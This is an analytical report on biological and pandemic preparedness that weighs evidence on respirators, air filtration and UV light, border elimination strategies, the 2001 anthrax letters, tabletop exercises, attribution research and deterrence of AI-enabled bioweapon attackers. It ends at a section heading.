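Protective equipment also has to fit the people who wear it. In 2016, advisers recommended regular fit-testing, but the stockpile still had too few sizes and shapes of FFP3 mask. The health service increased the range from four types to 12 during the pandemic, when staff were already short of equipment and had begun to doubt its quality.

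### Filters and germicidal light

Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, filters remove particles from the air, and germicidal ultraviolet (UV) light kills or disables the organisms those particles carry. Engineers compare these methods using equivalent air changes per hour, the number of room volumes of clean air that would have the same effect each hour. If air mixes evenly, the concentration of infectious particles is inversely proportional to this number. In an office with one air change per hour, equipment that adds the equivalent of 2.5 more would cut the concentration to 29% (1/3.5) of its earlier level. Patel and colleagues recommend enough equipment to provide 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour in all vital workplaces.

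Most of the trials have taken place in care homes, where residents spend nearly all their time indoors and infections are common. *Cluster randomized controlled trial (RCT) of Air Filtration to prevent Respiratory Infections* describes AFRI-c, a trial of portable high-efficiency (HEPA) filters. The trial's results appeared in July 2026 as *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*. *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care* (2024) reports a smaller trial of similar equipment. The main evidence on UV light comes from *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) and *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026).

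| Study | Equipment | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFRI-c | HEPA filters in bedrooms and shared rooms | 90 homes | No evidence of fewer infections |
| 2024 filter trial | HEPA filters in bedrooms | 135 residents | 25% infected with filters, 34% without; not significant |
| Shoubridge and colleagues | UV in shared areas | 4 homes | 9% lower rate (from 23% lower to 9% higher) |
| Kristensen and colleagues | Far-UVC in shared rooms | 1 home, compared with 10 | 88% lower rate (66% to 96% lower) |
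| Kristensen and colleagues | Far-UVC in shared rooms and bedrooms | 1 home, compared with 10 | 31% lower rate (from 77% lower to 107% higher) |

The smaller filter trial could easily have missed a real benefit, but AFRI-c is less likely to have missed one because it collected more than 195,000 days of residents' symptom data. Two earlier reviews also found that portable filters didn't reduce respiratory infections in private homes and offices.

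Shoubridge and colleagues designed their trial to detect a 50% reduction, so it was unlikely to confirm one of 9%. They also modelled cumulative infections over 110 weeks and found 12.2% fewer a week with the lights on, a statistically significant difference. InSight+ (2026), an Australian medical publication, emphasises this result. But the researchers added that analysis after the pandemic had forced them to extend the trial, so the comparison they had planned from the start deserves more weight. Both results are compatible with a small benefit.

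Far-UVC is short-wavelength ultraviolet light that people can safely share a room with, within official exposure limits. It looks very effective in laboratory studies. In one, light of roughly the intensity that Kristensen and colleagues used in care homes was as effective as 35 to 184 air changes an hour. Their care-home results are much harder to interpret. The home with lamps only in its shared rooms did far better than the one that also had them in bedrooms, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the lamps were responsible. The home that did better also cleaned its shared rooms daily, while the other cleaned them weekly. The researchers did not assign homes at random, and their listed affiliations include the lamps' manufacturer. They call the results preliminary and want a randomised trial.

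The disappointing results so far may partly reflect the setting. Care workers wash, feed and dress residents at close range, where a filter across the room does little. An office or a control room might benefit more, but there is little evidence from such places. Better trials are under way. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a trial, due to run until April 2026, in which researchers put 848 UV devices in 12 French nursing homes and secretly blocked the light in some of them. *Air purifiers in classrooms for infection control* (2026) lists three randomised trials in schools, completed or in progress.

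### Distancing and isolation

Isolation separates people known to be infected, while distancing reduces contact among everyone. Isolation disrupts far fewer lives, but it depends on finding infected people before they pass the disease on. That was difficult with COVID-19 because many people spread it without symptoms. Distancing doesn't require a test, so governments can use it before one exists.

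There is good evidence that distancing slows an epidemic, but the size of the effect is uncertain, as the dispute over the Inquiry's estimate of 23,000 avoidable deaths shows. It is harder to know how long a country can keep distancing up. School closures led to lost learning, mental health problems and strain on families, and planners had mostly left such harms out of their calculations. In the supplement to *Mitigating Future Respiratory Pandemics in Low-, Middle- and High-Income Countries*, Doohan, Johnson and colleagues reviewed 46 modelling studies of measures against hypothetical respiratory pandemics. Only four counted the economic cost of closing workplaces, and none counted the long-term loss of learning. Only three applied to low- or middle-income countries.

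These harms are a reason to prefer short restrictions that end transmission over long ones that only slow it. They are also a reason to want clean air and respirators, which, if they work, would let people keep going to work and school.

### Elimination, borders and islands

Some governments tried to keep COVID-19 out, or to eliminate it whenever it got in. Under this strategy, a lockdown lasts until transmission stops, perhaps a few weeks, and life can then return to nearly normal while border controls remain. Most countries aimed instead to keep infections low enough for hospitals to cope, which meant imposing and lifting restrictions over a much longer period.

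Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, compared age-adjusted excess deaths in 193 places in 2020 and 2021. They identified five that had explicitly pursued exclusion or elimination: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan.

| Group | Number of places | Excess deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion or elimination | 5 | −2.1 |
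| All others | 188 | 166.5 |
| High-income region | 35 | 27.8 |
| Islands | 48 | 64.8 |
| Non-islands | 145 | 194.3 |
| Oceania | 12 | 34.4 |
| Caribbean | 16 | 114.0 |

The gap between −2.1 and 166.5 exaggerates what the strategy achieved, because the 188 other places include most of the world's poorest countries. The high-income region is a fairer comparison for most of the five, and it averaged 27.8 deaths per 100,000, even with Australia and New Zealand included. A difference of about 30 per 100,000 would still be roughly 20,000 lives in a country the size of the United Kingdom.

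The list of five also depends on judgement. Other researchers had counted Iceland, Japan and South Korea as elimination countries, but Boyd and colleagues left them out because their governments had not adopted elimination as a goal. Iceland and Japan still had fewer deaths than expected over the two years, so a country could do very well without aiming for elimination.

Four of the five are islands, so it is hard to separate the effects of strategy from those of geography. In their study of preparedness scores, Boyd and colleagues attribute the islands' lower mortality (59 per 100,000, against 193 elsewhere) more to isolation and border control than to internal health capacities. An island has fewer entry points to watch and no commuters crossing a land border every day.

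But being an island was not enough to keep mortality low. The Caribbean had more than three times the excess mortality of Oceania. The median country in Oceania kept its strictest border controls for 768 days, compared with 109 in the Caribbean. Among islands that used those controls, longer closures were associated with lower mortality, with a correlation of −0.62, compared with −0.13 elsewhere. The pattern was clearest among the poorest islands, where those with long closures averaged 12 excess deaths per 100,000 and those with shorter closures averaged 153. Among the richest islands, the length of the closure made little visible difference.

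Even for islands, this doesn't prove that closed borders saved lives. In the 19 islands with data on government corruption, the association with closures shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for corruption. Competent governments may simply have done many things well. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a country that has kept a virus out has much more reason to keep its border closed than one where infection is widespread.

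Mongolia shows that a landlocked country can exclude a pathogen. It kept its strictest border controls for 406 days, required travellers to quarantine in supervised facilities, and had fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021. But it has only two neighbours and a small population, so Germany or France could not easily copy it. Geography probably did much to make exclusion possible, but governments still had to choose it and carry it out.

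Boyd and colleagues found no consistent relationship between border restrictions and economic growth, but among rich non-island countries, those with the longest closures grew more slowly than those with shorter ones. Keeping a pathogen out only postpones infection unless a vaccine or treatment arrives. New Zealand reopened in 2022, after vaccinating its people, and its cumulative deaths stayed below the expected number until April 2023.

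### What is in place in 2026

Governments already have the powers and experience to restrict contact and close borders. These are the most developed defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, but also the most costly to use for long. Snyder-Beattie notes that Finland and Switzerland also have enough civil defence shelters built to withstand biological and chemical threats for all their citizens, but these would hold only about 0.2% of the world's population.

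Stockpiles of protective equipment exist, but the British case shows that they may not be in good condition. The United States distributed more than 85 million disposable respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to the National Academies. Elastomeric respirators are much rarer in health care. A National Academies committee could identify only two American health institutions that used them exclusively or as their main type, according to Infection Control Today's report on the committee's 2018 findings.

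The larger stockpile is still a proposal. Snyder-Beattie wants 30 million elastomeric respirators for American critical workers by the end of 2027, for less than $500 million. That budget allows under $17 each, while *The four pillars* gives a usual price of $20 to $80, so it assumes that buying in bulk would lower the price. Even at $50 each, the total would be $1.5 billion for equipment that can last more than ten years in storage. Cost is therefore a weak objection to stockpiling respirators, but a stronger one to installing UV lamps in millions of buildings before anyone has shown that the lamps prevent infections.

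In Britain, Hallett made 11 recommendations, including digital purchasing systems within three years and a stockpile that reflects a wider range of pandemics. The prime minister's office told STV News in July that it would respond "in due course". In *Biosecurity Strategy*, written for the training organisation BlueDot Impact, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) say that the necessary measures exist but the teams to deploy them don't. That is fair for respirators, which factories already make, but it overstates how ready far-UVC is, because researchers have yet to establish how much it protects people outside a laboratory.

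## What is different when an outbreak is deliberate?

Most evidence on preparedness comes from natural outbreaks, but much of it also applies to deliberate ones. In both, nurses treat patients the same way and respirators filter air equally well. Laboratories still have to confirm cases, and governments still have to act early.

People decide whether and when to attack, so records of natural outbreaks are a poor guide to how often attacks will happen or how bad they will be. An attacker may also try again, so officials dealing with one outbreak might have to hold back staff and medicines for another, even while hospitals are short of both.

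A deliberate outbreak is also a crime, and possibly an act of war, so police, intelligence agencies and armed forces join the response. Health officials want to share samples and test results quickly, while investigators have to protect evidence and may want to keep their findings secret. Governments may suspect one another, and a country that expects blame has a reason to withhold information. The dispute over how COVID-19 began shows how suspicion can damage cooperation even when a virus's origin is unproven. Gavi's chief executive expects it to become harder to tell whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate.

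### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax bacteria to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died.

On 2 October a seriously ill man arrived at a Florida hospital, where Larry Bush, an infectious disease specialist, suspected anthrax the same day. A state laboratory confirmed it two days later. The laboratory belonged to a network that CDC and its partners had set up in 1999, partly to prepare for bioterrorism, so earlier planning did help. But several people in New York and New Jersey already had anthrax infections of the skin, which their doctors recognised only after news of the Florida case led them to consider anthrax.

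Tommy Thompson, the US health secretary, said on 4 October that the Florida case appeared to be isolated and mentioned that the patient had drunk from a stream. This reassurance looked careless when more cases soon appeared.

On 15 October a Senate office opened one of the letters, and staff there began taking antibiotics that day. The letter had passed through the Brentwood mail-sorting centre in Washington, but officials thought the workers there were not in danger and kept the centre open until 21 October. Two of the workers died. Many of their colleagues, most of whom were Black, believed the government had cared more about the Senate's staff. Health agencies have to change their advice as they learn more, but people who feel they were treated worse the first time have less reason to trust the new advice.

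CDC recommended a 60-day course of antibiotics to about 10,000 people. The national stockpile, created in 1999, could supply the drugs, but CDC researchers later found that only 44% of people had taken the full course, with 64% doing so at Brentwood and 21% at a mail centre in New York. Many people stop taking a medicine when they feel well and the side effects are unpleasant, and a larger stockpile wouldn't change that.

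Public fear created much of the laboratories' work. The laboratory network tested more than 125,000 samples for 22 cases, or over 5,000 per case. Some samples came from buildings contaminated by the letters, but many were hoaxes or harmless powders reported by worried people. A natural outbreak of the same size would have strained laboratories across the country far less.

After the 2001 anthrax attacks, the FBI needed the letters as evidence, while health officials needed the results of tests on them to work out who was at risk. They had little experience working together, but have since trained staff for joint investigations. The FBI closed its case in February 2010, long after the health emergency had ended.

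These events are the best American record of a public health response to a biological attack, but anthrax doesn't spread from person to person. Officials could protect people by finding out where the letters had been. They never had to trace contacts or consider closing schools, so the 2001 response is weak evidence of how the country would contain a contagious disease while the police looked for whoever had released it.

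### What the exercises found

Governments and research organisations use tabletop exercises to fill some of this gap. The organisers describe an emergency in stages and ask the players what they would do at each. In Clade X, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018) ran in Washington, the players acted as American leaders in meetings of the National Security Council. The centre's Event 201, the following year, used a natural outbreak. Three more recent exercises involved AI:

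- FP Analytics' *Fighting ‘Smart’ Pandemics* (2024) describes one that the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine held with CEPI.
- Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, give the full account of NTI's exercise at the Munich Security Conference, the fifth in a series.
- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten sessions that RAND ran with one scenario, which combined an accidental release with a race for biological weapons.

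| Exercise | Organisers | Players | Main recommendations or priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clade X, May 2018 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 10 people prominent in national security or epidemic response | Make vaccines and drugs for new diseases within months; strengthen public health; prepare security agencies for epidemics |
| Event 201, October 2019 | Johns Hopkins, World Economic Forum, Gates Foundation | Leaders from business, government and public health | Plan to use companies' capacity; enlarge international stockpiles; keep travel and trade going; counter false information |
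| Fighting "Smart" Pandemics, February 2024 | FP Analytics and CEPI | 24 senior leaders from security, health and technology | Widen access to medical supplies; govern risky technology better; fund biodefence between emergencies |
| NTI–Munich, February 2025 | NTI and the Munich Security Conference | 14 senior leaders and experts | Fund research on safeguards; set up national AI institutes; share good practice globally; use AI in preparedness |
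| Viral Uplift, reported April 2026 | RAND | 119 officials, analysts and experts | Improve surveillance and early warning; expand intelligence; monitor the spread of weapons |

The Clade X exercise ended in a simulated catastrophe. Tom Inglesby, who led it, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *6 ways countries can prepare for the next infectious disease pandemic* (2018) that the world could in theory detect a potential pandemic early and contain it, "but practically probably not".

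The FP Analytics exercise most directly illustrates how a deliberate origin might change decisions. Pairs of players represented governments, international bodies and industry. While the cause was uncertain, they talked mostly about vaccines, protective equipment and public trust. When they learned that a terrorist group was responsible, they shifted their focus to security. The players representing China treated the virus as a weapon of mass destruction. Those representing the UN's disarmament office began an investigation under the Secretary-General's Mechanism, the UN procedure for examining alleged use of biological weapons. Others called for tighter laboratory security.

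However, the organisers revealed the group's responsibility only after a vaccine had already slowed the fictional pandemic, so players could turn to security without neglecting patients. In a real attack, officials might have to choose between the two while hospitals were full, which the players never had to do.

NTI also found major gaps in coordination and information sharing between health and security officials in an exercise set in the fictional country of Vestia. The participating experts disagreed about whether the UN needed a permanent coordinator, and about how much attention and money to spend on finding the perpetrators. After a 2022 exercise with 22 leaders on gaps in international capabilities, NTI judged the system for assessing outbreaks of unknown origin inadequate. WHO handles disease and the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism handles alleged attacks, so if it's unclear whether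 an outbreak is natural or deliberate, both might wait for better evidence.

In 2025 the players in Munich still thought existing institutions lacked the expertise to deal with AI-enabled threats. They wanted an international forum to discuss the risks but had little interest in a new treaty or agency. They also judged that current capabilities for containing outbreaks could not manage the risks in the scenario. Nevertheless, three of the organisers' four recommendations concern safeguards on AI and biology, and preparedness appears mainly in the fourth.

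National coordination is a problem too. Clade X assumed a working National Security Council attended by senior officials. The White House pandemic office has since lost almost all its staff. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) called on President Trump to restore the White House's biodefence capacity and update the national strategies.

The FP Analytics players ran into supply shortages familiar from COVID-19. The team playing the Africa Centres for Disease Control had too few respirators, and the India team had too few vaccines. Both looked to regional manufacturing. The industry team replied that distributing vaccines worldwide was complicated and asked governments to plan with companies in advance.

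A war would make such shortages worse, because armed forces might need the same transport and medical supplies as civilian hospitals. Planners who prepare for wars and outbreaks separately may be counting the same supplies twice. In May 2026, an exercise at the US National Defense University covered military logistics and health security together. The Pandora Report (2026) describes it as among the first structured exercises to do so deliberately.

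### How far to trust them

The people who write these exercises usually know beforehand what they want to recommend. Six months before Clade X, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said in *Center for Health Security to host Clade X* (2017) that the exercise would illustrate policies that the United States and the world "will need to pursue". Two days before Event 201, the center (2019) and its partners announced an "immediate need" for cooperation between governments and companies. CEPI's director of biosecurity titled an account of the 2024 exercise *Bringing the 100 Days Mission to the Munich Security Conference*, and a 100-day vaccine came up in the discussion. Teaching and persuasion are legitimate reasons to hold an exercise, but when the conclusions match what the organisers already believed, they add little evidence for those beliefs.

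The choice of players also matters. In Munich in 2025, several players cited the DNA synthesis industry's voluntary screening of orders as a model, and two of the 14 players worked for a DNA synthesis company. Severance and colleagues also report that no player favoured waiting to see how the risk developed, but this agreement is less impressive because an organisation that campaigns on the risk chose the players.

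The organisers also decide how bad the outbreak gets. In the Munich model, distancing and masks cut transmission by 40% from day 30, and no vaccine arrives until day 400. The reproduction number starts at 2.4, so a 40% cut leaves it at 1.44 and the outbreak keeps growing whatever the players say. The model then vaccinates 4 million people a day worldwide, which Severance and colleagues describe as close to the peak during COVID-19. The real peak, in mid-2021, was around 40 million doses a day, and 4 million is roughly what the United States managed by itself. At the model's rate, it would take more than five years to reach everyone. The mistake barely affects the death toll because the scenario ends as vaccination begins, but it shows how easily a weak assumption can go uncorrected in an exercise where nobody's decisions depend on it.

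In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that nightmare scenarios have taken over policy on unconventional weapons. This is a fair criticism of exercises that treat a vivid story as evidence of likelihood. The Munich players called their scenario plausible, but specialists had written it to be plausible, so we can't infer from the players' agreement how probable it is. A planner could still have good reason to rehearse an unlikely disaster, because a system that copes with it should also cope with many smaller ones.

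An exercise also cannot show that its recommendations work. Event 201 recommended keeping travel and trade going in a severe pandemic, which was conventional advice at the time. Within months, some of the places that would end up with the fewest COVID-19 deaths had closed their borders. The players could discuss the economic cost of closing a border, but they could not find out how many lives it would save.

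None of these exercises tested whether participants later performed better than similar people who hadn't taken part, so the belief that rehearsal improves a real response is based mainly on cases such as South Korea's 2019 exercise. Britain, by contrast, did not act on many of the lessons of Exercise Cygnus.

Exercises are better at finding specific gaps that someone can check. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Table of Lessons Identified* (2023) reproduces the findings of Exercise Cygnus, which included a lack of surge capacity in some areas and a need to better understand how the public would react to a severe pandemic. Officials could have confirmed the lack of capacity by counting staff and equipment. The public's reaction was harder to check, and it would matter even more in an attack, when people might fear one another as well as the disease.

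RAND ran the same scenario with ten groups, so researchers could see which disagreements recurred. Shenk and colleagues found that players' advice consistently depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on dangerous people. Despite these disagreements, enhanced surveillance and early warning emerged as the most important capability to build. Girven, one of the researchers, describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The sessions are therefore reasonable evidence of how American experts think under uncertainty, but much weaker evidence of what would happen in an outbreak.

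In March 2021, NTI held an exercise about a fictional outbreak. A real outbreak of the same disease began around the same time as the one in the scenario, and social media users spread rumours about the coincidence. NTI's *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* now includes a note about it. Such rumours could do more damage after a real attack, when governments would be asking the public to believe their account of its origin.

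The most useful recent exercises may be those that test working systems. WHO's *Practicing today for tomorrow's emergencies* (2026) reports that Exercise Polaris II brought together 26 countries and territories and 600 health emergency experts in April 2026. Countries activated their emergency workforce structures, and WHO simulated matching their requests for extra help with what its partners could provide. Organisers can time these tasks and repeat them after making changes, which would give them a measured result. Britain's Exercise Pegasus also tested working systems, and the UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) records a plan to add a recovery phase in 2026. But neither WHO nor the UK government has described its fictional outbreak as deliberate, so these exercises may have given health officials little practice in working alongside a criminal investigation.

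## Does being prepared discourage an attack?

Exercises usually start once an outbreak is under way, so they can't show whether better defences would have deterred an attacker. If better defences do deter attackers, preparedness might offset part of a rise in attempts caused by AI. This idea has become prominent in American policy. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, reports that a RAND study published in August 2026 presents public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. In the same month, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues built a strategy around the idea in a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center.

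### Punishment, denial and resilience

Deterring people means persuading them not to do something they could do. Deterrence by punishment threatens them with sanctions, prosecution or military force afterwards. Deterrence by denial reduces what they can expect to gain. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argued after COVID-19 that denial was "now more possible than ever before" because the pandemic had brought new technologies into use.

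In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues that NTI commissioned, Amanda Moodie Muldowney of the US National Defense University explains why punishing a biological attack is difficult. Countries that have renounced biological weapons can't retaliate in kind, and most have never said what they would do instead, so an attacker has to guess. A victim might not admit it was attacked, since doing so could expose weaknesses in its health system. Russia repeatedly vetoed UN Security Council action over Syria's chemical weapons, which suggests that a powerful ally can block collective punishment.

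Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider both traditional approaches insufficient, because attackers may stay hidden or may not care about the risk. Their alternative, "deterrence by resilience", aims to lower an adversary's confidence that misuse will succeed, spread or bring any advantage. It combines prevention, detection, attribution, readiness, response and recovery. They argue that attacking a country becomes less attractive as the country becomes harder to hurt and quicker to recover, even if nobody can identify or punish the attacker.

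They present this as a shift away from denial, but most writers use "denial" to mean limiting what an attack can achieve. The programme is new mainly in its emphasis on recovery and its breadth. The label matters less than whether potential attackers would behave as the theory predicts.

### The steps in the argument

For preparedness to deter an attack, four things have to be true:

1. Preparedness would greatly limit what the attack achieved.
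2. The potential attacker believes this.
3. Preparedness would take away something the attacker wants.
4. The attacker responds by giving up, and doesn't simply choose another country or another weapon.

COVID-19 provides some mixed evidence on whether preparedness limits harm. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues mostly assume the other three premises, which concern what attackers think.

A simple model of an attacker's decision shows how the parts fit together:

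net gain = p × B − q × R − C

Here p is the chance that the attack achieves its aim, B is how much the attacker values that aim, q is the chance that the attacker is identified and punished, R is how much the punishment would hurt the attacker, and C is the money and effort the attempt would take. A calculating attacker goes ahead if the result is above zero.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that B and R are both 100, C is 20, p is 50% and q is 10%. The net gain is 50 − 10 − 20, or 20. If preparedness lowers p to 40%, the net gain falls to 10 and the attack still goes ahead. If it lowers p to 25%, the net gain is −5 and the attacker doesn't attack. An improvement in preparedness may therefore deter nobody unless it is large enough to make the net gain negative. If AI then halves the cost of an attempt to 10, the net gain rises to 5 and the attacker would go ahead again. An attacker who doesn't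 care about punishment would have gone ahead even before AI lowered the cost, because their net gain was already 5.

### Finding out who was responsible

Attribution means working out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who was responsible. Attribution raises q in the model. Investigators need early samples, a record of how the disease emerged and spread, and reference material to compare the samples with. They also need police, health and intelligence agencies to share what they know. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that no single American authority oversees the procedures for this.

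Past investigations have been slow. An accident at a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people in 1979. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say that attributing it took nearly twenty years, although the study they cite appeared in 1994, fifteen years after the accident. They also say that attributing the 2001 anthrax letters took "nearly a decade", but the dates they give are seven years apart. Even the shorter delays were far too long to guide an immediate response. The American biodefence strategy of 2022 set a goal of characterising a threat within a week of obtaining a suitable sample, but characterisation is only one part of attribution.

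The US government's main research programme on detecting genetic engineering was FELIX (Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators). IARPA, the agency that funds research for American intelligence services, started it in June 2018. According to IARPA's *FELIX* page, existing detection methods were usually slow and expensive, and recognised only some kinds of change. FELIX aimed to produce better methods that could give an early alert.

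Berkeley Lab's *Natural or Not?* (2023) describes the tests. Government scientists prepared nearly 200 harmless altered organisms and mixed them with natural ones, without telling the research teams which were which. The targets were to correctly identify at least 99% of the natural organisms and at least 90% of the altered ones. The best combination of computer models met the first target but identified only about 72% of the altered organisms, still a considerable improvement on earlier methods.

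Even a 1% rate of false alarms matters when engineered organisms are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 samples contain one. At the rates in the tests, the models would flag about 7 of those 10 and about 100 of the other 9,990, so only about 7% of the alarms would be real. An alarm would justify further investigation, but it would be far too little evidence to accuse a government.

A correct result also doesn't show who or what caused an outbreak. IARPA's *Biointelligence and National Security in the 21st Century* (2022) credits FELIX with contributing to the first public statement by American intelligence agencies that the COVID-19 virus was not genetically engineered. People still dispute whether the virus came directly from animals or from a research accident, because an unaltered virus could have come from either. If scientists find that someone engineered an organism, they still have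 to establish who did it and whether its release was deliberate.

In a separate competition in 2020, a machine-learning system identified the correct laboratory for 81.9% of engineered DNA sequences. It could choose only among laboratories it had data on, so the figure doesn't show how well it would handle DNA from other laboratories. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues conclude that FELIX proved the concept but nobody has turned it into a working service. The United Nations procedure for investigating alleged attacks has never been used for a biological one.

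Gregory Lewis, who formerly led biosecurity research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimates that effective attribution would reduce biological weapons activity worldwide by 10% to 25%. Attribution deters only people who need to stay hidden, and Lewis guesses that the prospect of a covert attack provides about half of the motive for pursuing biological weapons. Attribution might remove at most half of that motive, which gives the upper limit of 25%. These figures are one expert's judgement about a capability that doesn't yet exist. Lewis thinks better intelligence about secret programmes would probably achieve more.

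### States

Governments have economies, armies and populations to lose, so they are the most likely to weigh the consequences of an attack in the way deterrence theory assumes. The introduction to the NTI collection cites a study that found 44 countries had been suspected of having a biological weapons programme since 1915. The study judged that 23 had or probably had one, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Most of the countries with programmes had abandoned them by the time they joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

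Sherwood-Randall and colleagues attribute this restraint to the disgrace that using such weapons would bring and the danger of the disease returning home. Neither depends on how quickly the target could make a vaccine, so it is hard to credit the restraint to the preparedness of potential victims. Michelle Bentley, a professor of international relations, likewise argues in the NTI collection that policymakers have neglected the taboo against biological weapons and should do more to strengthen it.

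The bioethicists Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that a government that released a highly contagious and deadly pathogen would probably endanger its own citizens and leaders. They propose making sure that every government knows this, and knows that the others know it too. But they recognise that a state with an excellent vaccine, or with better health care and cleaner indoor air than its enemies, would have less to fear from its own weapon. They doubt that any government could secretly vaccinate its whole population, and even a vaccine that protected 97% of people might leave the other 3% to die. Still, preparations that make a country a less attractive target could also weaken one of its reasons not to use such a weapon itself.

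Being identified or blamed might not deter some states. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham et al., 2026) summarises a March workshop at Lawrence Livermore, an American national security laboratory. Participants thought the intentions of China, Russia and Iran were unclear, but that North Korea probably intended to use biological weapons in a large war to make up for its military weakness. A government already fighting for survival has little reason to hide its role and may not care much about further punishment. Lewis adds that autocratic governments, especially those built around one ruler, may be more likely to pursue such weapons and to make errors of judgement.

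### Groups and individuals

Most terrorist groups want attention for a cause, and the Livermore participants thought this made biological weapons a poor choice for them. An outbreak may not look like an attack at first, and people may not believe the group that claims it. Explosives are quicker and more visible. These groups therefore have reasons to avoid biological weapons that are unrelated to preparedness. The threat of identification would also do little to deter people who intend to claim responsibility.

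The harder cases are groups that want mass death for its own sake. Jaime Yassif and colleagues, also in the NTI collection, quote an estimate that there were once 3,000 named apocalyptic groups worldwide. The Livermore participants considered such groups few and small. Both could be right if most of the 3,000 never considered violence, but the gap shows how little anyone knows about how many people would want to carry out such an attack.

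Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, writes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological weapons for six years and failed at every stage, despite having money and members with scientific training. The cult then killed people in the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a chemical weapon. Repeated failure seems to have changed its choice of weapon but not its wish to kill, so deterring a biological attack doesn't necessarily prevent an attack with another weapon.

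Preparedness could still influence someone who wants mass harm, because it reduces the harm an attack can cause. But such a person might settle for a smaller outbreak or try to cause a larger one. Yassif and colleagues therefore recommend focusing on what such groups can do. Their proposals for changing intentions apply only to states.

Deterrence can't directly prevent accidents, because nobody decides to have one. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest that attribution would also create consequences for mishandling pathogens. That might make laboratories more careful, but it could also give them a reason to hide an accident, which would delay the public health response.

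### Objections and replies

Potential attackers may not know how prepared a country is. Lewis replies that deterrence depends on what they believe, so a government can publicly demonstrate some of its abilities and keep the details secret. Uncertainty might then deter cautious attackers. But COVID-19 publicly exposed weaknesses in countries thought to be well prepared, and official inquiries have since described their failures in detail. Governments need that openness to improve, even if it makes bluffing harder.

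Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks bluffing about preparedness would be dangerous, because a country that claims to be ready when it isn't may encourage states and terrorists to develop weapons. In this view, convincing attackers that an attack would fail takes fast surveillance, a health system that can sustain a long emergency, an industry that can quickly produce countermeasures, good coordination across government, and the public's cooperation. The United States fell short on all of these to some degree in 2020. Unlike nuclear defence, which is largely up to the government, biological defence also depends on millions of people agreeing to follow advice.

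Defensive work can also look threatening. During the Second World War, the United States began its biological weapons programme partly because it feared a German one, but Hitler had banned such weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supports better public health but wants civilian agencies to run it, partly to avoid this kind of mistake. American policy is moving towards military involvement instead. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency sponsored the National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026). *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (Tune, 2026) describes a senior Pentagon official presenting the effort to more than 100 leaders in March.

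Preparedness also varies between countries, so an attacker might choose a less prepared one. If the disease were contagious, it could still reach the better-prepared country after spreading unchecked elsewhere. The best response is to help other countries prepare, which Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend. They also report that the United States has been withdrawing from partnerships that do this.

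Deterrence is hard to measure, mainly because nobody can observe an attack that it prevented. Biological attacks are very rare, but Buchanan and colleagues report that their near-absence "has no good explanation" and that deterrence "seems to operate weakly". The taboo against biological weapons, the practical difficulty of using them and the appeal of other weapons could each explain why attacks are rare. Historians can sometimes learn from archives and interviews why a government gave up a weapons programme, and Nathan Paxton of NTI calls for more such research.

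### Whom AI would add

Whether deterrence could offset a rise in attempts depends on who makes the extra attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unprepared country would face 10 attempts over a long period, six from attackers whom preparedness can influence and four from attackers whom it can't. If preparedness deters half of the six, seven attempts remain. Now suppose AI triples the number of would-be attempts from 10 to 30.

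| Source of the 20 extra attempts | Attempts without deterrence | Attempts with deterrence | Rise for the prepared country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of attacker, in the same proportions as before | 30 | 21 | 3× |
| Only attackers whom preparedness can influence | 30 | 17 | 2.4× |
| Only attackers whom it can't | 30 | 27 | 3.9× |

Existing deterrence offsets part of the rise only if the new attackers are easier to deter than the old ones. If anything, the forecasts suggest they are harder to deter. In Righetti's model, AI increases risk by enabling more individuals and very small groups to make a virus, and theories of deterrence apply least well to them. AI could also help less capable states, which may be easier to deter, so the true figure might be below 3.9, but there is little reason to expect it to be below 3.

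## How does preparedness compare with preventing misuse?

If deterrence does little to offset a rise in attempts, governments can still reduce the risk by making misuse harder, mainly through safeguards on AI systems and checks on who buys synthetic DNA, or by limiting the harm from any outbreak that follows. Most people in the debate want some of both but disagree about which deserves more money and attention.

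### The case for resilience

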